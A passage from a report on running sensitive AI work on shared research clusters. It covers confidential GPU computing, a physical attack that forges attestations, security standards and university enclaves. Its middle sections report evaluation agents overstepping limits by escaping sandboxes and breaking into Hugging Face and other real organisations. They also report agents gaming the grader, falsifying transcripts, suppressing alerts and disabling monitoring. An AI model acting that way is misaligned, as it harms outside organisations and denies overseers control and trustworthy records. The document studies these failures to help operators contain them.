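Results on older GPUs are broadly similar. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) cites a loss of 4 to 8 per cent on the H100, but warns that this applies to particular workloads. On the H200, *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the loss was large for short inputs and small batches but shrank as inputs and batches grew. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly stable loss, but with the protection on, the larger of its two models could reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests.

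A loss of a few per cent is small compared with leaving half a node idle. But to keep the loss that small, a centre needs staff who can adapt the serving software and keep it up to date. Confidential mode also disables the usual tools for measuring GPU performance, because they could leak protected data. This makes it harder to tell why a job is slow.

### Timing leaks and physical attacks

Encryption hides the contents of memory but not how long an operation takes. *When Agents Handle Secrets* notes that a language model reads memory in a predictable sequence as it generates text, which a neighbour may observe even when the data is encrypted. Researchers have not yet studied this systematically. NVIDIA restricts some precise timers in confidential mode, which should help. *Behind Bars* could not test its attack on MIG with confidential computing because NVIDIA had not released the driver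 that supports both together.

The design protects a confidential job's secrecy and integrity, but whoever controls the server can still stop the job. Gu, Valdez and colleagues point out that much of NVIDIA's software is closed, so outsiders can't easily check it. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in both Intel's and AMD's protections, and fixing them takes firmware updates. A centre that is slow to install patches would weaken the security of its confidential jobs as well as its ordinary ones.

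In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, a physical attack on these protections. They placed a recording device on the connection between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory, the current standard type. By analysing the encrypted traffic, they recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, some of which were fully up to date. These included some of the keys that sign attestations. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

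Someone with a stolen signing key can make an unprotected machine appear protected. The researchers showed that this also defeats attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs, because that attestation relies on the confidential virtual machine in the main processor. A developer's server could then check the signed statements, find nothing wrong and send the decryption key to a machine where the attacker can read everything. According to SecurityWeek, two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had worked only on older DDR4 memory and so had not affected the newest protections.

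Intel (2025) replied that its protection is still not meant to prevent physical attacks of this type. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it planned no mitigation. Operators therefore have to prevent the attack by controlling who can touch the servers.

An attacker has to open a server to fit the device, so a thief with only a login can't do it. But technicians regularly take cluster nodes out of service to replace faulty memory, so one more node offline for an afternoon might not attract attention. A centre could log every time somebody opens a server and, for nodes that run sensitive work, require two people to be present when one is opened. The developer can also accept attestations only from machines the university has registered, so that a key stolen from a server elsewhere would be useless.

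### Availability on research clusters

In late 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* found confidential H100s in production only at two commercial providers, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, and no cloud provider yet offered Blackwell GPUs in this mode. A university could rent such a service for a short evaluation. The cloud company's administrators normally couldn't read the weights, but the university would still depend on the company to secure its machine rooms.

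A research cluster can't simply turn the feature on for every job, because it requires a main processor that supports it and virtual machines, which many clusters don't use. Isambard-AI's processors are Arm designs, so they have neither Intel's TDX nor AMD's SEV-SNP. A centre with recent Intel or AMD servers and Hopper or Blackwell GPUs could set aside a few nodes for confidential jobs. The rest of the cluster would still run at full speed, and a small team would have fewer machines to configure and guard.

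## Running dangerous-capability evaluations on a shared cluster

A dangerous-capability evaluation may require the operator to protect the machine, its other users and the outside world from the model, whereas confidential computing protects the model from the people who run the machine.

In the simplest evaluations, the model only answers written questions, and the main hazard is what the answers contain. Tests of hacking ability usually run the model as an agent. A program gives the model a task, then repeatedly runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. The commands run in a sandbox, a computer or container set aside for the test, which may have software tools and a network connection. Testers often switch off the safeguards that ordinary customers get.

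An agent under test is assigned to find weaknesses in computers, and it starts with permission to run code on the cluster, whereas an outside attacker first has to steal a login.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, asks models to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Academics at the University of California, Berkeley, and three other institutions designed it, according to *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026).

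OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. But the agents needed to install software, so they could all reach an internal service that supplied software packages and had internet access. In its technical report, OpenAI explains that the agents found previously unknown flaws in the service and used the service to message one another and reach the internet.

Investigators from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

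The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator access to parts of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. The agents also misused accounts and services elsewhere, and later took administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data.

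METR concluded that the intruding agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's scoring program worked, whereas Hugging Face thought they wanted the answers. Some tasks may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from that group. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but wrongly believed that the scoring program would reject it. The attack therefore gained them nothing. Nobody had asked for the attack, so a university couldn't rule out a similar one just by checking that a research group had good intentions.

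| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message system, and some unauthorised internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to the evaluation and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of the package service. They took it offline and then rebuilt it |
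| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion by an unknown party |
| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion, told Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation |

OpenAI blocked the evaluation 23 days after the June alert. The on-call staff had correctly identified the source, which may have made the alert seem less serious, since a hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious activity. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't understand why the messages another team had noticed in May mattered.

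OpenAI later stopped all use of the main model involved. In August it said it had paused two weeks of training on models meant for release and that many hacking-related workloads would stay paused until they met a tougher security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. These allegations are unproven. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

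### Open connections at Anthropic and AISI

Other evaluators then found that their agents had reached real systems without having to break out of the test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left them connected. The models mostly assumed the real systems were part of the exercise. The earliest incident dated from April, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed an intrusion.

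AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which testers had deliberately left internet access on. In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. The virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems as intended, but they did not protect people outside AISI.

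Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues that OpenAI suffered an ordinary failure of isolation, because every agent could reach one shared service with network access. The criticism is fair, and encouraging for other operators, who already know how to avoid such designs. But up-to-date software wouldn't have been enough, because the agents found flaws that nobody had known about, so removing a connection is much safer than relying on the software that secures it.

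### What the host must supply

An evaluation in which a model runs commands needs a network with no route to the internet or to other tenants, including indirect routes through shared services. Researchers can copy the software they need into the sandbox before the run begins. Anthropic concluded that testing every route beforehand could have helped prevent its incidents. A host should run these tests itself instead of relying on the research group's description. OpenAI now uses two separate layers of network controls for its riskiest work, so that one mistake doesn't create a route out.

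Some tests are less realistic without internet access, because a human attacker would use the internet. AISI still permits access in some cases, but somebody now has to justify it each time. A university could reasonably refuse all such requests at first, because a copy of selected web pages will be enough for many tests.

Each run also needs a disposable machine, normally a virtual machine that the host creates for that run and deletes afterwards. Deleting the machine removes only what is on it, so the host also has to clear any storage that more than one run could reach. On 19 July, agents in a new OpenAI test found material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access. At AISI, one agent left public instructions that later agents found and followed. A virtual machine also isn't a perfect barrier. One of OpenAI's agents gained administrator powers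 on the virtual machine around its sandbox, though the outer network controls blocked its first attempt to reach the internet.

Each run should also have its own credential, which gives access only to what that run needs and expires when the run ends. Many of OpenAI's research jobs had shared one credential for the package service, and agents used it to gain administrator access. Separate credentials let staff tell which run did what.

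Staff need a way to stop a run immediately without relying on anything the agent might have changed. They can block the node's connections at the network switch, which preserves the evidence in the node's memory, and then power the node off through the management network. AISI ended all its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. OpenAI is building a tool that can stop every run of a particular test or model across the company. A similar tool would help on a cluster where one evaluation has spread over dozens of jobs.

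The agent must not be able to alter the logs. METR judged that agents had falsified about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI, however, says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. According to California's complaint, OpenAI also reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A host can protect its logs by recording commands and network traffic outside the sandbox and sending the records to a server that no job can reach.

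Somebody has to watch the logs during the run. AISI's general security monitoring caught its incident three days after the first unauthorised action, and AISI is now adding monitoring designed for evaluations. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the software by studying this incident, so it may do less well on the next one.

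Finally, the host must name a person on duty who can stop the run without asking the project's leader. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This deadline is sensible. The agents took less than 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several clusters, so someone who first saw the alert the next morning could easily be too late.

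Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes at least five people, since a week has 168 hours and staff take holidays. Few university teams could afford this for an occasional test. A centre could instead run evaluations only in working hours, which would suit the six-hour job described earlier. Longer tests would have to pause each evening and resume from a saved state, or wait until the centre could arrange night cover.

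### Why an ordinary job falls short

A scheduler starts jobs efficiently and shares the machine fairly, and it is generally built on the assumption that a job does what its owner wants. The table shows what an evaluation would typically get if a researcher submitted it like any other job.

| What the evaluation needs | What an ordinary job on a shared node has |
|---|---|
| No route out | Connections to shared storage and the scheduler, and often to other nodes and the internet |
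| A disposable machine | An operating system that stays in use for the next job |
| Separate credentials | The researcher's own account, with access to all the researcher's files |
| An immediate stop | A cancel command, which may not reach other jobs or outside services that the agent has started |
| Protected logs | Output files that the job itself can change |
| A person on duty | A start time that depends on the queue and may be the middle of the night |

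Running an agent under the researcher's own account is particularly dangerous. Without exploiting any flaw, the agent can read any SSH keys in the home directory, open other models in the project directory and submit more jobs.

Running the job in a container isolates it only partly. Apptainer, for example, normally gives a container access to the user's home directory and the node's network. Administrators can turn off this access, but the container still shares the node's kernel. One group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a container through a recently published Linux flaw and took control of the host machine. A cluster that needs a day or more to patch all its nodes would be exposed to the same kind of attack, and to container-software flaws such as NVIDIAScape.

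Giving the evaluation a whole node protects neighbouring jobs on that node, but the job can still reach the shared file system and the scheduler. A better arrangement is to run the model on the GPUs and the agent's commands in a sandbox on separate, ordinary computers. Only text passes between them, through the controlling program. An agent that took over its sandbox would then find no weights there to copy and no cluster account to use. A centre could buy a few sandbox computers fairly cheaply because they need no GPUs.

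The controlling program then becomes the most important thing to protect, because it connects to both sides. It should accept only text of a limited length from the sandbox, and it shouldn't run on a login node or under a researcher's normal account.

A test made up only of written questions needs much less than this. If no program carries out the model's answers, the model can't use them to attack the cluster, and an ordinary job on a whole node may be adequate. The answers may still be dangerous for people to read.

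### Storing hazardous questions and answers

Evaluators in biology reduce the problem by limiting what they write down. WMDP, a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that the Center for AI Safety and its partners released in 2024, tests knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It omits the most sensitive questions and substitutes others on neighbouring subjects, so a cluster can store it like any other public dataset. However, a good score shows only that a model probably has the dangerous knowledge too.

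More direct tests need more protection. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories, and its creators don't publish the full set. AI companies commonly report scores from biological tests and describe the tasks in general terms, but withhold the models' detailed answers. Readers then have to trust the testers' marking. An outside expert can reduce this problem by reading a sample of the answers under supervision.

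Hacking tests produce a different kind of hazardous record, because their transcripts can contain stolen information. The transcripts from OpenAI's incident contained other organisations' passwords and keys, some of them still valid. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the models reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. The host should therefore treat every transcript as sensitive until somebody has checked it.

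The evaluators restricted these records in several ways. METR's team worked at OpenAI's premises with access to about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI let METR publish at most 30 direct quotations from the agents' private reasoning, citing its intellectual property. It could also remove other non-public information. METR said the removals weren't important to its conclusions, except where noted otherwise in its report. Anthropic said it would release one lightly edited transcript and withhold the others for now to protect the affected organisations. When agents find a software flaw, the testers can tell its maker privately and keep the details restricted until a fix is available. OpenAI reported one flaw this way on 6 July, the day after staff found that agents had taken control of the package service.

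It would make sense for only the people who mark the answers, and perhaps one outside reviewer, to read the raw output. The rest of the project can usually work with scores. The raw output therefore needs a separate directory with its own encryption key. Support staff also need a way to investigate a failed job without seeing its output, since error messages often quote the text that caused the problem. The host should agree a deletion date for the output before the work starts, though it may have to keep the logs for longer in case somebody later discovers an incident.

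Anthropic's experience shows why complete records matter. Its first review missed some transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for METR, and identified a fourth incident, from January. A list of every run, with its network access and the location of its transcript, would make such a search much more reliable.

Software often has to do most of the reading. METR's investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable, and used about $400,000 worth of model access during the investigation. A university would have less text to check, but sending transcripts to an outside company's model would take hazardous text off the cluster. The university could instead run a public model inside the enclave, though the checks would be somewhat less accurate.

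### The comparison with biological laboratories

Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes have long used biosafety levels to decide what work they may do. American guidance from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health defines four levels. Level 1 is for microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill. Level 3 is for those that can cause serious or fatal disease when people breathe them in, and it requires features such as controlled airflow and two sets of self-closing doors. At level 4, staff handle microbes inside sealed cabinets or wear full-body suits with their own air supply.

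A laboratory at the higher biosafety levels must show that its procedures and its building, including the ventilation, work before it opens and brings in dangerous viruses, and it must retest them regularly. A committee at the institution typically also reviews the proposed experiments.

Evaluators have sometimes run dangerous tests before confirming that their systems could contain them. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after finding that agents had taken control of a shared service, and the agents reached the internet again the next day. It later decided to suspend such work until the systems met a stricter standard, which is much closer to laboratory practice. A cluster could likewise test an enclave and record which kinds of evaluation it can safely contain before accepting proposals.

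The biosafety levels also depend on what people do with a microbe. During the Covid pandemic, laboratories could run many routine tests on patient samples at level 2, but needed level 3 to grow the virus. Similarly, a model that answers multiple-choice questions needs less containment than the same model given hacking tools and access to a network.

The comparison between microbes and model weights is weaker for theft. Microbes can reproduce, so a thief needs only a small sample, but growing and using them still requires equipment, materials and skill. A thief can copy weights perfectly in minutes and send them anywhere, and nothing appears to be missing because the original stays in place. Even the owner may lose track of copies. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down the models involved in its incident, then found another version still in use six days later.

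Recovery also differs. When researchers at a Beijing institute caught SARS in 2004 and the disease spread outside, health officials ended the outbreak by tracing and isolating people. But nobody can isolate every computer that might hold a leaked model. The biosafety levels deal mainly with accidental infection and release, and laboratories have separate rules to prevent theft. Likewise, a cluster could contain agents very well but still fail to keep its model weights secret.

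Evaluators test a new model because they don't yet know what it can do. Biologists usually know which microbe they are handling, but when a sample is unidentified, laboratories often handle it more cautiously until they know more. A host could do the same with an untested model by starting it with few tools and a short time limit.

Models also improve much faster than viruses change. Airflow that contained a virus last year will probably contain it this year, but AISI admitted that it was too slow to reconsider internet access as models became more capable. A cluster's approval to run evaluations should therefore specify the most capable model it covers, and the host should repeat its tests before accepting a stronger one.

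## What security a cluster needs before it hosts sensitive work

A centre considering sensitive AI work can check its cluster against published security requirements before anyone brings in a model. SP 800-234 is NIST's guidance specifically for clusters, while many contracts for sensitive data require a different NIST document, SP 800-171. Neither is mainly about model weights, which RAND's five security levels address. A cluster can therefore meet one set of requirements and fall well short of another.

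### NIST's guidance for clusters

SP 800-234 is an overlay, a document that adapts an existing list of security measures to a particular kind of system. It starts from the "moderate baseline" in NIST's SP 800-53B, which has 287 measures, called controls, for government systems where a breach could do serious but not catastrophic harm. The final version (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026) came out in May 2026 and tailors 60 controls to clusters.

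*High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025, public draft) tailored the same number of controls on the same baseline and added one from outside it, a limit on how many sessions one user may have open. Of the resulting 288 controls, 228 apply to clusters unchanged. Much of the tailored advice differs between the four zones, so a strict rule for administrators needn't slow down the compute nodes.

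Under the draft's rule on accounts, a person's role determines which zones they can enter. The researcher running the evaluation job described earlier could log in to a compute node only if the scheduler had assigned it to them. They could open files on shared storage but couldn't log in to the storage servers. To apply this, a centre would set its compute nodes to refuse logins from anyone without a running job, as MIT Lincoln Laboratory already does. Administrators would also need separate, ordinary accounts for their own research, so that a faulty research program couldn't damage the whole machine.

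The login rule requires users to give a second factor when they enter the cluster, but not when they move between nodes, unless they change identity. On Isambard-AI, where researchers have a separate account for each project, moving from an open project to a sensitive one would presumably count as a change. The rule protects well against stolen keys but poorly against an intruder who takes over a session. The draft notes that operators often set no time limit after which users must prove their identity again, because interrupting a session can ruin a long job. Administrators do not get this exemption in the management zone.

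Administrators should reach the management zone by an approved route, such as a gateway machine, that ordinary users don't share. A centre would start by listing everything connected to its management network, including monitoring tools and web pages like RIKEN's status page, then move or disconnect anything that users or the public can reach.

The draft's tailored guidance for GPUs is one sentence, which tells operators to clear one user's data before giving the chip to the next. A centre can test this by leaving harmless, recognisable data in a GPU and checking whether the next job can find it. The draft has no such rule for users who share a GPU at the same time, which is a large gap for a university that divides its GPUs. It suggests that a cluster with several tenants may need its own overlay.

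Many of the overlay's 60 changes relax a control. For example, clusters don't have to keep a list of approved programs, and may leave internal network traffic unencrypted if the network is private. The control on detecting unauthorised changes covers the system's own software but not users' files. A centre could follow the overlay closely and still not notice that someone had altered a model's weights, so the research group has to check them itself.

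These relaxations are reasonable for most science, and Guo and colleagues present the document as guidance that operators can customise further. Organisations outside the US government may use it voluntarily. Nobody certifies a cluster against it, so two centres that both claim to follow it may have quite different security.

NIST lists protecting AI models among its aims, but it didn't design its draft overlay to stop a foreign state from stealing one. The draft doesn't limit how much data may leave the cluster or require operators to hide model weights from administrators. Its baseline is meant for systems where a breach would cause moderate harm, and NIST's guidelines don't apply to US national security systems unless the responsible officials approve.

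### SP 800-171 and sensitive-data contracts

US agencies often share information that isn't secret but shouldn't become public, such as technical drawings for military equipment. They call it controlled unclassified information. SP 800-171 sets out how universities, companies and other organisations outside the federal government should protect it. NIST derived the requirements from the same moderate baseline, keeping the parts that matter most for confidentiality. The third revision, from 2024, has 97 requirements.

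Organisations have to meet SP 800-171 when a contract or data agreement requires it, as defence contracts commonly do and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) does for some genetic data. A university that ignores the standard can lose the contract or access to the data, so it has a much stronger reason to comply than to follow voluntary guidance.

The document requires a second login factor for both ordinary and administrator accounts. Organisations must screen people before giving them access, encrypt the protected information in storage and in transit, and block network connections they haven't explicitly allowed. They must also keep and review logs. These requirements mainly protect confidentiality, so they are less useful for evaluation answers and scores, which someone could alter without stealing anything.

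Unpublished weights from a private company don't normally count as controlled unclassified information. The company can still require SP 800-171 in its loan agreement, so that neither side has to draw up its own list of requirements. The company would also need to add protections specific to the weights, particularly limits on copying.

### What RAND's levels require

Each of RAND's levels includes everything in the levels below it. The table gives a few of the additions at each one.

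| Level | Examples of what it adds | Outside standard | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Second login factor, access logs, standard security products | – | – |
| SL2 | Weights only on servers; hardware security keys for sensitive actions; qualified staff always available | – | – |
| SL3 | Software that makes weights hard to copy; joint approval of sensitive access; a programme against insider threats | SP 800-171 or equivalent | 2 |
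| SL4 | Isolated storage; hardware limits on output; confidential computing | FedRAMP High, the strictest US tier for government cloud services | 4 |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret information | 8 |

SP 800-171 is only one of many requirements at SL3, so a university certified under it may still let researchers copy weights freely or have no way to detect a dishonest employee.

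SL2 is already demanding for a university. The University of Florida's *Facilities* (2026) lists 34 research computing staff for more than 7,000 users, so the five people needed for round-the-clock cover would be about 15 per cent of the team. RAND leaves insiders out of its SL2 threat model, although it calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. The omission is a particular problem on a shared cluster with thousands of account holders.

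RAND offers its security levels as rough benchmarks for security teams to adapt. The experts it interviewed largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and expected it to require help from national security agencies.

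The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to weights, with some wanting a number in the low tens. The 20 or so administrators planned for Isambard-AI could account for most of that number if they all had access to the relevant storage. The experts were equally divided on limiting output. Some considered it extremely useful, while others thought it would seriously harm legitimate work without stopping theft. The objection about legitimate work is much weaker for an enclave that exports only scores and short answers.

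### How the requirements compare

The table compares the NIST documents with RAND's levels. RAND itself places SP 800-171 within SL3. The matches in the last column are row-by-row judgements that neither NIST nor RAND has endorsed.

| Area | SP 800-234 (draft wording) | SP 800-171 | RAND's levels | Closest match to the NIST documents (judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Second factor on entry and on changing identity | Second factor for all accounts | Second factor at SL1; hardware keys for sensitive actions at SL2 | SL1, or SL2 with hardware keys |
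| Administrators | Separate route and separate ordinary accounts | Only the privileges each person needs | Joint approval of sensitive access at SL3 | SL2 |
| Storage | Users can't log in to storage servers; encryption varies by system | Encryption of protected information | Managed keys at SL2; isolated storage at SL4 | SL2 if a separate system manages the keys |
| Egress | Outside connections pass through the access zone | Connections blocked unless allowed | Restricted copying at SL3; hardware limits at SL4 | SL2 |
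| GPU sharing | Memory cleared between users | No unintended transfer through shared resources | Dedicated devices for weights at SL3; confidential computing at SL4 | Below SL3 |
| Hardware | General supply-chain controls, not adapted to clusters | A plan for supply-chain risks | Security-minded purchasing at SL3; audited hardware at SL4 | SL2 |
| Staff vetting | General screening controls, not adapted to clusters | Screening before access | Insider-threat programme at SL3; occasional integrity tests at SL4 | Below SL3 |

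RAND warns that extra investment against one type of attack doesn't make up for weak defences against another, because a thief needs only one way in. Excellent login security, for example, does little to protect a model if the cluster has no control over copying.

A well-run cluster that met both NIST documents might reach SL2 if it added hardware keys, outside security reviews and staff on call at all hours. To reach SL3, it would mainly have to change how researchers use the weights. RAND wants authorised people to work with them through software that makes copying difficult. In an ordinary project directory, any member can copy a file with one command. A centre could make this change for a few projects without affecting anyone else, which is the main argument for an enclave.

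### Enclaves that universities already run

The University of Florida has operated a restricted system beside its supercomputer, HiPerGator, since December 2017. The university's *HiPerGator-RV* compares the restricted system to a bank vault where each customer has a private deposit box and a secure area in which to open it. Researchers store and work on their data in virtual machines inside the university's data centre, and see the results on their own screens through a secure connection. The data can include patient records, student records and export-controlled information.

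The software that manages all this is TiCrypt, which the company Tera Insights developed with the university. A separate virtual network links the enclave to some engineering laboratories, where researchers build and test export-controlled devices. The university also has to protect each laboratory it connects.

The enclave is approved for NIST's moderate baseline and for SP 800-171 Revision 3. In April 2026 it was also under review for Level 2 of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the US defence department's scheme for checking its contractors. The university designed it to work like a very large workstation, so it suits an evaluation on a few GPUs better than a training run across hundreds.

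Florida has also raised the security of its main supercomputer, HiPerGator. It has held a certificate since March 2023 from HITRUST, an organisation that sets security standards used mainly in health care. It has met SP 800-171 since May 2025, according to the University of Florida's *UF leads the way in protecting research data* (2025). Researchers can therefore use the whole machine for many kinds of regulated data. Securing the whole machine avoids the cost of idle equipment in an enclave, but every user has to follow stricter rules, including those who have no sensitive data.

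Much of the cost of such a system is staff time. The University of Florida pays its research computing staff's salaries centrally and offers researchers subsidised prices. Renting machines from a cloud company would not remove the staff work. The university points out that institutions keep most of the responsibility for complying with privacy, export and NIST rules even when the provider secures the building.

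The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme that gives researchers access to computing and data, began a pilot in January 2024. It included a secure branch, led by the NIH and the Department of Energy, for research that needs extra privacy and security. Like Florida's enclave, this branch shows that public research computing can host restricted data, but it focused mainly on sensitive datasets rather than on preventing the theft of model weights.

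British researchers are trying to put enclaves inside national AI supercomputers. Their project, FRIDGE, extends an existing trusted research environment, such as one that holds medical records, onto part of Isambard-AI or of Dawn, a supercomputer at Cambridge. It works in three steps, as O'Reilly (2026), in *FRIDGE*, explains:

1. The supercomputer's host isolates a group of computers from the internet and the rest of the machine.
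2. The organisation that runs the trusted research environment takes control of those computers and sets them up under its own rules.
3. An encrypted tunnel connects them to the original environment, and they can communicate with nothing else.

FRIDGE has an isolated network and an access network. The Alan Turing Institute, which leads the project, requires the isolated network to block all outgoing traffic except a few named connections to the access network. The access network can connect outwards only to selected container registries. On cloud-like systems, the group may not share resources with other tenants, which avoids most of the problems with sharing GPUs.

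The host and the research environment's operator must agree who is responsible for what. Madge, also at the Turing Institute, describes an arrangement in which the operator decides who may use the data and the host supplies secure infrastructure. This lets a hospital or university keep its existing approval process. But an intrusion could involve two organisations' staff and logs, so the people on duty need to know in advance who can disconnect the system.

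The developers had a working prototype on Dawn before they began preparing to use it for real research. By February 2026 they planned to test it with three collections of health data, including 170,000 brain scans and, from a separate source, UK Biobank's records on 500,000 people. They still had to work out how to support hundreds of projects and thousands of researchers, and what to offer researchers who had no existing research environment to extend.

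DARE UK's *FRIDGE unlocking AI supercomputing for secure sensitive data research* says the team will publish its software, policies and legal agreements, which should make the system much cheaper for others to set up. The cluster would still continually lose some capacity, because nobody else can use the isolated computers when they are idle. Ten isolated nodes on Isambard-AI would take up 40 of the cluster's 5,448 GPUs, about 0.7 per cent.

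O'Reilly warns that FRIDGE may not be enough for highly sensitive data, because the host could still look inside the isolated computers, even though it is not legally allowed to. A planned extension would use confidential computing to keep the host out. That would be difficult on Isambard-AI because its processors lack the features that NVIDIA's GPU protection relies on.

Enclaves for medical data also offer a simple way to control copying. King's College London's *CREATE TRE Architecture Design* gives ordinary users read-only access to datasets and makes importing and exporting separate permissions. People who approve exports need training, and the system logs each export. An evaluation project could split the work the same way, with researchers running tests and a different person releasing the scores. But read-only access alone doesn't prevent copying, since anyone who can read a file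 can usually save a copy inside the enclave.

### Four projects and where they belong

Where a project should run depends on what the researchers bring, what they need to do with it, and who might want to steal or misuse it.

| Project | Best place | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public weights with harmless tests | Shared cluster | Anyone can already download the model |
| An open model with its safeguards removed | Shared cluster with a private directory, or an enclave if the researchers add dangerous abilities | A thief could usually make the same model |
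| Unreleased weights from a company | The developer's own service, or a dedicated machine if the research needs the weights | Nobody can recall a leaked copy |
| An agent tested for cyberattack ability | Dedicated sandbox machines, with the model running elsewhere | The agent begins with permission to run commands |

**Public weights.** An ordinary job on a shared cluster is enough for a group that wants to measure how well a public model solves mathematics problems. The group should compare the model's checksum with the developer's and keep unpublished answers in a directory that only the markers can open. SP 800-234 is a sensible standard for the centre to apply to the whole machine. Anyone can download the weights, so the export checks and delays of an enclave aren't justified.

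**A model with its safeguards removed.** The same group might remove the model's safeguards to see whether it could answer questions about planning a cyberattack. If the researchers haven't added new abilities, a capable thief still gains little from the altered weights. A private directory on a shared cluster is proportionate, preferably with a whole node for each job. The group shouldn't let other cluster users send requests to the running model, since some who lack the skill or patience to make their own version might misuse it.

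If researchers train a model on restricted biological data or teach it a dangerous skill that public models lack, its weights belong in an enclave with strict limits on outbound data transfers. Hazardous answers may also need such an enclave, even when the weights don't. A centre should therefore ask what the researchers will add to the model and what they expect it to write, as well as whether it refuses requests.

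**Unreleased weights.** A company might offer a university a model several months before release. RAND's security levels apply here because they cover models that a separate organisation runs on its own premises. Leading state-backed groups could plausibly try to steal the weights, and SL4 is the level meant to stop their ordinary operations. Florida's enclave is unusually well documented, but its approvals correspond to only part of what SL3 requires.

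Most evaluations should therefore use the developer's service, which keeps the weights off the university's machines. Researchers would have to accept that the developer might see their questions, change the model during the study or withdraw access. An agreement can fix the model version and restrict who reads the questions, but researchers can't easily check whether the developer follows it.

A group studying how a model works internally may want to inspect or change its weights as well as read its answers. The developer could provide tools for this through its service or let the group work on its premises, as OpenAI did with METR's investigators. If neither option would work, the university needs a dedicated machine with confidential computing, a cap on outbound data and very few administrators.

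A single server can hold a large model. According to the University of Florida, each of HiPerGator's 63 newest AI nodes has eight GPUs with 180 gigabytes of memory each, for a total of 1.44 terabytes. A model with a trillion weights would fit on one such node at eight bits per weight, with room left for its working data. The university might afford the server more easily than the guards, specialist staff and repeated testing that SL4 requires, and it should decline to host the weights if it can't provide them.

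The separate sandbox computers described earlier are a better choice than an enclave for testing a hacking agent. An enclave is designed mainly to stop people from taking data out, but the agent starts inside and may try to take control of the machines around it. The model that drives the agent can run in an enclave, on another machine or through its developer's service.

A FRIDGE enclave would be a poor place for the sandbox if the enclave's tunnel led back to a system that also held medical records, because an agent that escaped might be able to reach them. A centre could instead use FRIDGE's approach to isolation to build a separate group of computers, connected only to systems that hold nothing valuable. The centre would still need the other controls on agents, including a person who can stop the run.

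### Who should check compliance

Any of these arrangements may be weaker in practice than its written rules suggest. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, compared seven US systems for enforcing security rules in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The study was meant to provide lessons for AI companies, but a university that holds a company's weights would raise many of the same problems.

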